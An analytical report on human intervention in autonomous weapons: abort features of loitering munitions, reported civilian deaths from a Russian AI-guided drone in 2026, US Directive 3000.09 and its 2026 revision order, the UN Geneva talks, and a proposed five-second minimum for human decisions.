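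### Weapons with and without an in-flight abort

Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions. Manufacturers advertise most such weapons as having a human in the loop. The operator can usually still abort a strike after authorising it, so the abort is a second check on a human decision.

The Israeli Harop gives its operator four chances to prevent a wrong strike. The operator chooses the area where it circles, can redirect it in flight, inspects the target on video before authorising the attack, and can abort the dive. According to its manufacturer, the munition can attack again after an aborted dive. Popular Science's *Everything to know about Switchblades, the attack drones the US gave Ukraine* reports that operators of the American Switchblade can also call it off and recover it if they see that it no longer has a target.

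The older Harpy, made by the same company as the Harop, automatically breaks off its attack and resumes searching if the target radar stops transmitting. This feature does little for civilians living next to the radar, because only the crew can switch off the transmitter. The manufacturer added a data link in the early 2000s so that operators could designate targets remotely, but Bode and Watts could not establish when armies use the Harpy autonomously and when they control it manually.

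The boundary can also shift without a change to the hardware. Sari describes the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided munition that recognises its target by comparing camera images with examples it has learned. The pilot normally assigns a target to each weapon before release. If the weapon cannot find that target, the user's policy determines whether it may attack another, though the manufacturer has described automatic selection of a second target only as a possible future addition.

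Most of this information comes from manufacturers, who have an interest in presenting their weapons as both capable and under control. The published descriptions of these weapons also omit how long before impact the abort stops working, which is needed to judge its usefulness. An abort that works until half a second before impact is far more useful than one that stops working five seconds before.

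### Limits that do not depend on a fast operator

A weapon can hold fire by default. In the example, the munition would keep circling until the operator approved the lorry as a target, so an operator who looked five seconds late would delay the attack instead of killing the family. But a real rocket launcher could drive away during the wait, and a jammer that blocked the approvals would prevent every attack. If a gun guarding a checkpoint waited 7.5 seconds, a car bomb moving at 15 m/s would come about 113 metres closer.

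Sari considers another kind of default, in which the weapon breaks off its attack as soon as it detects a possible danger to civilians or their property. The software then never has to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, which he thinks current AI cannot do. He adds that the rule would severely limit the weapon's usefulness, because civilian buildings are harder to avoid than civilians themselves. The rule also works only if the sensors detect the civilians, and they may not if a person is only three pixels wide in the image.

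Bode and Watts recommend limits on how large an area such a weapon may search and for how long. The table uses invented numbers to show why this helps. Suppose there are two civilian lorries in every square kilometre and the software mistakes one lorry in 200 for a rocket launcher. In the last row, 50 more lorries drive into the area every hour.

| Search | Lorries in view | Chance of at least one false match |
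|---|---|---|
| 4 km², a single pass | 8 | 4% |
| 100 km², a single pass | 200 | 63% |
| 100 km², nine hours | 650 | 96% |

The figures apply only if the munition does not find a real launcher first and its mistakes are independent. Nine hours is the endurance the Harpy's manufacturer advertises. To use the smaller area, a commander must know the launcher's location to within a kilometre or two, and a launcher that moves during the flight will escape.

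Limits on target type work differently, by ruling out attacks on the objects that software is most likely to confuse with civilian ones. Bode and Watts would forbid these weapons to target people and allow them to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and air-defence radars. They would also keep the weapons out of populated areas and exclude machine learning from the targeting software, since its results are hard to predict. An army that accepted all these limits could not use autonomous weapons against infantry, against fighters in pickup trucks or in most urban battles, even though these may be the situations in which it most wants to protect its own soldiers.

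A limit on the number of engagements does not prevent the first mistake. If the gun in the example had to stop for approval after ten rounds, it would fire ten rounds at the civilians instead of 55. During a mass attack, the same pause could stop the gun from firing when the defenders needed it. A loitering munition has this limit built in, because it destroys itself in its first attack, but an army that launches 50 of them with the same software largely removes that limit.

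Slowing a weapon down is most harmful when the weapon defends against other machines. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone destroys incoming Russian drones without approval for each one, according to *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. It argues, much as Hawley does about mass missile attacks, that waiting for approval could lead to more deaths than it prevents. This argument is convincing for a weapon whose targets are uncrewed and airborne, but not for one that attacks vehicles on a road.

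### Software that recommends targets to people

Much of the public argument about AI in war concerns decision-support systems, which analyse intelligence and suggest targets for people to decide whether to attack. Sari distinguishes these systems from autonomous weapons because they inform decisions to use force but do not apply it.

A munition's flight time sets a physical deadline for intervening, but a target recommendation from software can often wait an hour if the commander allows it. Reviewers of these recommendations run short of time when the software produces targets faster than they can examine them, or when their superiors want quick results.

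The Ukrainian platform Avengers analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, The Cipher Brief reports. People validate the targets before anyone attacks. At that rate, a single reviewer working around the clock would have about 50 seconds per target, while ten reviewers on duty at all times would each have more than eight minutes. The article does not give the number of reviewers, so the volume alone is not enough to conclude that the checks are superficial.

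In Gaza, Israeli forces reportedly used two systems, Lavender and The Gospel, to generate and rank targets for human approval. Hindustan Times attributes this to +972 Magazine and the Guardian. The Israeli military denied this, telling the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The Cipher Brief writes that exhausted reviewers may rubber-stamp recommendations they cannot properly evaluate, and that observers have already seen this in Gaza, but it gives no review times or error rates to support the point.

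Very brief reviews of targets would be a serious failing, but they are a different problem from a late override. A reviewer who approves a wrong target has authorised the strike, so nobody is trying to stop it. A faster way to abort would help only if somebody discovered the mistake during the attack.

The Cipher Brief proposes a cap on how many urgent alerts each person receives and suggests treating approval rates close to 100 per cent as a warning. The cap limits the workload directly, but the approval rate is harder to interpret. If 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong and hurried reviewers catch only a tenth of the mistakes, they approve 99.5 per cent of recommendations. If only 0.5 per cent are wrong and careful reviewers catch every mistake, they also approve 99.5 per cent. An army could tell the two cases apart by inserting known false targets and counting how many the reviewers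 reject.

### The record in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times investigated the attack in August. An expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

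Russian operators sent the drone to a petrol station 14 km behind the front line. Its software then selected a target during the final approach, probably the propane tanks its makers had trained it to recognise. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded close to people sheltering there.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), summarising the investigation, reports that the drones in this attack carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none of the group of about six was transmitting. Even an operator who recognised the danger at once would have had no way to send an abort command.

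The operators deliberately sent a weapon to a petrol station in a city. The software apparently picked the kind of object it was meant to, but the drone hit something else on the way. The deaths therefore do not seem to have resulted from a wrong prediction about civilians either. A limit on target type or a ban on use in populated areas would have ruled out the attack, but better recognition of propane tanks would not have saved anyone.

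The evidence for autonomy is substantial but comes mainly from one side. Ukrainian officials said that the drone's small Nvidia computer was unencrypted, so specialists could read the terrain images and the list of target types stored on it. The officials showed reporters two other drones with such computers, but Meduza notes that the published article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. *ООН закликала заборонити автономну зброю після повідомлень про російські ШІ-дрони в Україні*, from the Ukrainian outlet Irtafax, adds that Reuters could not independently verify the reports. Many other outlets covered the attack, but those relying on the same investigation add no independent confirmation.

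In Russian-occupied Crimea, Ukraine is also testing drones that select their own targets. Its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has spoken about the tests. By late August, Meduza had found no reports of deaths from the tests.

An earlier case, from Libya, remains in dispute. According to the Red Cross's law and policy blog (ICRC, 2023), a UN panel of experts appeared to describe the Kargu-2 as an autonomous weapon that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used against militias in March 2020. STM, the manufacturer, replied that an operator carries out all the weapon's missions, though the company had previously advertised an autonomous mode. The allegation concerned militias rather than civilians and did not involve a failed attempt to stop the weapon.

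The reports from Gaza concern software that recommends targets, so they are evidence about human review, not about aborting attacks. There is even less evidence from Iran. The Cipher Brief mentions that both sides in the American and Israeli war with Iran are using thousands of cheap semi-autonomous attack drones, but it doesn't describe any individual strike or any attempt to override one.

There appears to be no publicly verified case in which an autonomous weapon attacked civilians by mistake and an operator tried to stop it too late. This does not show that operators usually succeed. Nobody can try to stop a drone that has no radio link, and when an operator has approved the target, investigators are likely to record a human error. A failed abort might also leave no trace in the wreckage. To confirm that one occurred, investigators would need the operator's video and records of when the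 operator sent the abort command and whether the weapon received it. The armed forces that hold such records have little reason to publish them.

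## Whether weapons must leave time for human intervention

Nobody outside the armed forces knows how often operators try and fail to stop an autonomous weapon. Even so, governments have to decide whether to require that every such weapon give its operator a chance to stop it. The United States has had written rules on autonomous weapons since 2012, but they do not require this.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

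Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomous functions in weapons. The version that took effect on 25 January 2023 (Department of Defense, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023) sets requirements for design, testing and approval. An official quoted by Breaking Defense (2023) stressed that it does not prohibit any particular weapon.

The central rule of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.

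Other provisions require a weapon to complete its attack within the time frame and area that its commander and operators intend. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from an operator before continuing. Its controls must show its status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. For weapons that use AI, the Pentagon's ethical principles also require that people be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

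Even with an off switch and limits on time and area, an operator may be unable to stop a particular strike. Switching off a launcher does not recall a missile in flight. The limits do not catch every misprediction either, because a munition can hit a family's lorry at the intended time and in the intended place. A weapon can request human intervention only after it detects that it is outside its limits, just as a Level 3 car requests a takeover only for a problem it has detected.

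The directive defines a class of "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons, which let people intervene and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". But the definition of an autonomous weapon system also covers weapons without this feature, so one that nobody can recall could still be approved.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. ETO, which catalogues AI legislation, lists a provision that would make the Pentagon notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and explain why.

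Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against very fast or mass attacks are exempt from the senior review if they fire at objects, not people. A defensive weapon without an override does not qualify, so designers have a practical reason to include one.

### Why "appropriate" sets no number of seconds

The range of weapons the directive covers helps explain why it does not define "appropriate". A ship's gun may have only a few seconds to stop a missile, while a loitering munition may search for a target for hours. Requiring at least ten seconds for human intervention would make the gun useless against such missiles but hardly constrain the munition.

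The United States has argued in the UN talks that no fixed level of human judgement suits every weapon. In its view, this judgement includes decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, as well as manual control of it. A commander could therefore exercise all the required judgement before launch.

A homing missile that locks on to its target after launch counts as semi-autonomous if the operator's tactics maximize the chance that it will find only the chosen targets, even if the operator cannot call it back.

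Even the definition of an operator-supervised weapon sets the deadline for intervention by the amount of damage, not by time. If commanders consider one wrong strike acceptable, an override that prevents only the second could meet the definition. The directive also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still completing the mission.

Reviewers could ask for two measurements for each weapon: its latest effective moment, and how long trained operators take to recognise a wrong target and send an abort. A fixed number for all weapons would be easier to check, but it would be wrong for many of them. The directive already calls for realistic testing, so these measurements would not need a new kind of review.

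### The 2026 order to update the directive

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the first time the directive has had a fixed revision cycle. The provisions above are from the 2023 text, and the update could change any of them.

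The memorandum aims to speed up the military's adoption of AI. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". The instruction to update the directive mentions respect for the chain of command but not human judgement.

A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or restricted the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes him describing the existing procedures as ensuring that weapons "allow for termination". This overstates the existing policy, which lets some weapons continue without an override.

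Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". Of these two terms, only "operator-supervised" implies that someone can stop an attack after the weapon has chosen its own target.

### From "timely intervention" to control at all times

Much of the international debate concerns meaningful human control, a disputed standard for how much human judgement must govern a weapon's use of force. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for "timely intervention and deactivation" in its position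 on these weapons. A more recent ICRC statement, in the Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* published by WFTV, urges more broadly that humans keep control over the use of force.

| Proposal or policy | Wording | When a person must be able to act |
|---|---|---|
| US directive | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | not stated; possibly only before launch |
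| US directive, operator-supervised weapons | "before unacceptable levels of damage occur" | during the attack, perhaps after a first wrong strike |
| US memorandum of June 2026 | "corrective action as needed" | not stated |
| ICRC, 2021 | "timely intervention and deactivation" | presumably before the harm |
| Stop Killer Robots | no weapons beyond meaningful human control | depends on what "meaningful" covers |
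| ICRC, 2026 | humans "retain control over the use of force" | arguably throughout the attack |

A "timely" intervention can be defined exactly as one that takes effect by the last moment when it could still change the outcome. A regulator could test a weapon against that deadline, although the result would depend on how alert the operator was.

No weapon could literally meet a rule requiring human control at all times, because no command can prevent a strike in the last instants before impact. A workable version would require control until the last moment when a command could still stop the strike. For a weapon with a reliable radio link, this is almost the same as requiring timely intervention. But a rule requiring control at all times would prohibit a weapon that continues its attack after jamming has cut the link, while a rule requiring timely intervention might allow it, on the argument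 that the operator had a fair chance to intervene earlier.

### The Geneva conference

Governments discuss these wordings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. According to Anews, a group of governmental experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the convention's review conference in November 2026, but did not decide whether the instrument should be legally binding.

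The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that it gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, with a binding protocol as one option. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

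The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, also lists Israel as an opponent. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a treaty, and around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 member countries can block a decision.

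In October, 163 states had supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. At least 35 of them must be outside the convention, since it has only 128 members. That is one reason supporters of a treaty might prefer to negotiate it somewhere else, where no single country has a veto. The countries furthest ahead with these weapons would probably not join such a treaty.

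Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one. It wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, already requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. But the protocol does not require a weapon to send back pictures that would reveal this. An operator with no picture and no radio link may never learn anything that would trigger the duty.

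### The five-second proposal

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement.

ARI bases its argument on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, which gets worse under time pressure. It writes that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation. Their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, after which more time adds little. ARI presents five seconds as the minimum that could make judgement possible, and adds that operators also need training, clear displays and commanders who expect them to question the software.

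Commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay would be exempt. Patriot would probably qualify, so the rule would probably not have applied to the 2003 shootdowns that supply much of ARI's evidence.

It is also unclear what happens when the five seconds run out. If the weapon then fires unless somebody has stopped it, the operator is still on the loop and has gained only a short delay. ARI apparently intends something stricter, because it describes the rule as making human authorisation the norm and full autonomy an exception. But a weapon that waits for approval already lets its operator take as long as they like. In that case the minimum mainly stops people approving targets too quickly, which could be useful where a tired reviewer would otherwise click through a list.

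### Whether five seconds is enough

ARI cites two studies for its thresholds. One is a laboratory experiment by Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) on how long drivers of automated cars need to understand the traffic around them. The other concerns tools that help soldiers identify friendly forces. Both tasks differ from deciding from moving aerial video whether the people beside a lorry are civilians.

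Even for drivers, five seconds is at the bottom of the range that researchers recommend, and latency reduces the time an operator has to respond. If the video takes one second to arrive and the command takes half a second to return, the operator has 3.5 seconds left, barely more than ARI's own minimum.

ARI's five-second window would be far too short by a standard the paper sets elsewhere. It says that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, the operator cannot process and override a recommendation, so the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless. ARI bases this claim on the Tornado shootdown and cites Hawley's *Patriot Wars* for a decision time of under ten seconds, but Hawley gives no such figure for either shootdown.

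A five-second wait helps more if the weapon then has to fly to its target. In the invented example of the lorry, the wait would have let even the operator who looked late abort in time. The automatic gun's rounds have almost no flight time, so the abort would still have arrived 2.5 seconds after the gun opened fire.

Human judgement would almost certainly take a different amount of time for a gun at a checkpoint than for a munition over open desert, which is an argument for setting the minimum time for intervention separately for each weapon.

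### An enemy who does not wait

An enemy whose weapons don't leave time for human intervention can fire first. ARI concedes that the side that observes, decides and acts faster has an advantage in combat. A five-second delay would make almost no difference against a parked rocket launcher. A vehicle moving at 15 m/s would travel 75 metres in that time, but a munition in the air can usually follow it.

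A delay to allow human intervention could decide a fight between two machines. In a hypothetical duel, two armed ground robots detect each other at the same moment. Each needs two seconds to aim and then fires every five seconds, and each shot has a 50 per cent chance of destroying its target.

| | Neither robot waits | Yours waits five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Only yours survives | 33% | 17% |
| Only the enemy's survives | 33% | 67% |
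| Both are destroyed | 33% | 17% |

A rule that weapons must leave time for human intervention gives the enemy one free shot, which halves a robot's chance of winning a duel. An army that expected many such duels would have good reason to oppose the rule.

In reply, ARI cites Scharre's argument that many weapons could keep a person in the loop with little delay, because the operator only has to authorise the target, not steer the weapon. This holds for most planned strikes but not for the duel. An attacking robot might not count as a defensive system, so its commander would need a waiver. The proposal doesn't limit how long a waiver may last, and if commanders issued one for a whole campaign, the only remaining requirement would be to notify Congress.

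Jamming can cut the link between a weapon and its operator. ARI calls this loss of communications the best operational case for autonomy, but also the situation in which the human safeguard is missing. A five-second window for intervention would then only delay the weapon, because nobody could use the window to intervene.

### Control before launch or a veto at the end

Supporters of a late veto argue that the decision to launch an autonomous weapon is incomplete. As Anews explains, the person who activates it may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. The ICRC contrasts this with a bullet, which has a predictable path. Nobody can recall a bullet or an artillery shell, but the person who fires it has normally chosen the target. If software chooses the target later, somebody should be able to check that choice when it is made.

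Their opponents reply that people make better decisions when they have time to think. Devitt, in *Meaningful Human Command*, compares the problem to an advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would accept if they became too ill to say. She proposes that commanders set out in advance what an autonomous weapon may do. Control then consists of choosing the target type, testing the software, limiting the mission's area and duration, and training the people who launch the weapon.

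There is good evidence that a late veto can be symbolic. Hawley reached that conclusion about Patriot crews who did not know how their software classified objects, and ARI writes that operators under pressure approve targets rather than decide on them. In addition to the veto, ARI wants developers to certify their systems before the Pentagon awards a contract, and to list known failures and settings where nobody should use them.

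But control before launch can also be symbolic if nobody does the work it requires. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials about ten military AI projects, including software that identifies targets. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

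Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to represent the whole programme. Some were at an early stage, not all were weapons, and most had taken at least first steps to follow the guidelines. Even so, the answers weaken the claim that thorough work before launch makes a veto unnecessary.

Testing has limits even when people do it properly. ARI recounts that the image-recognition software in Maven, a Pentagon system that analyses surveillance pictures, had been trained mainly on images from Afghanistan. When the Pentagon tried to use it to follow refugees in Ukraine, it performed too poorly to be useful until the developers added images from there. Analysts had time to notice the problem because nobody was using the results to fire weapons.

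### Errors that appear only after launch

The two kinds of control catch different errors, and the difference is clearest when the error becomes visible only after launch.

| What goes wrong | Control before launch | Veto during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The software confuses lorries with rocket launchers | realistic tests can reveal it | works if the operator can see the difference in time |
| Headquarters supplies the wrong coordinates | testing the weapon does not help | worked over Serbia in 1999, three seconds before impact |
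| A bus stops beside the target after launch | a shorter flight makes this less likely | works if the picture and the link last long enough |
| Jamming cuts the link | designers can make the weapon break off | does not work |

A hypothetical example shows how testing and a human veto combine. Suppose that 100 attacks would go wrong without either, 80 because of faults that tests could reveal and 20 because the scene changed after launch. Tests that find nine tenths of the faults would alone leave 8 + 20 = 28 wrong attacks. A veto that stops 40 per cent of wrong attacks would alone leave 60. With both, about 17 would remain. Testing prevents more wrong attacks than the veto in this example, but even perfect tests alone would leave the 20 caused by changes after launch.

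Mission limits can reduce those 20. If civilians arrive near the target at random, once every ten minutes on average, the chance that at least one has arrived within t minutes of the last human check is 1 − e^(−t/10). That is under 2 per cent after ten seconds, 39 per cent after five minutes and more than 99 per cent after an hour. A rule that the weapon must strike within ten seconds of the last human check or break off would therefore prevent most of these errors without requiring anyone to react quickly.

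A rule limiting how long a weapon may operate after a human check could not correct a mistake made during that check. It would also prevent a munition from searching for targets on its own for hours, which is the main reason to buy one. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 already requires each attack to stay within a time frame, but it lets commanders and operators choose the length.
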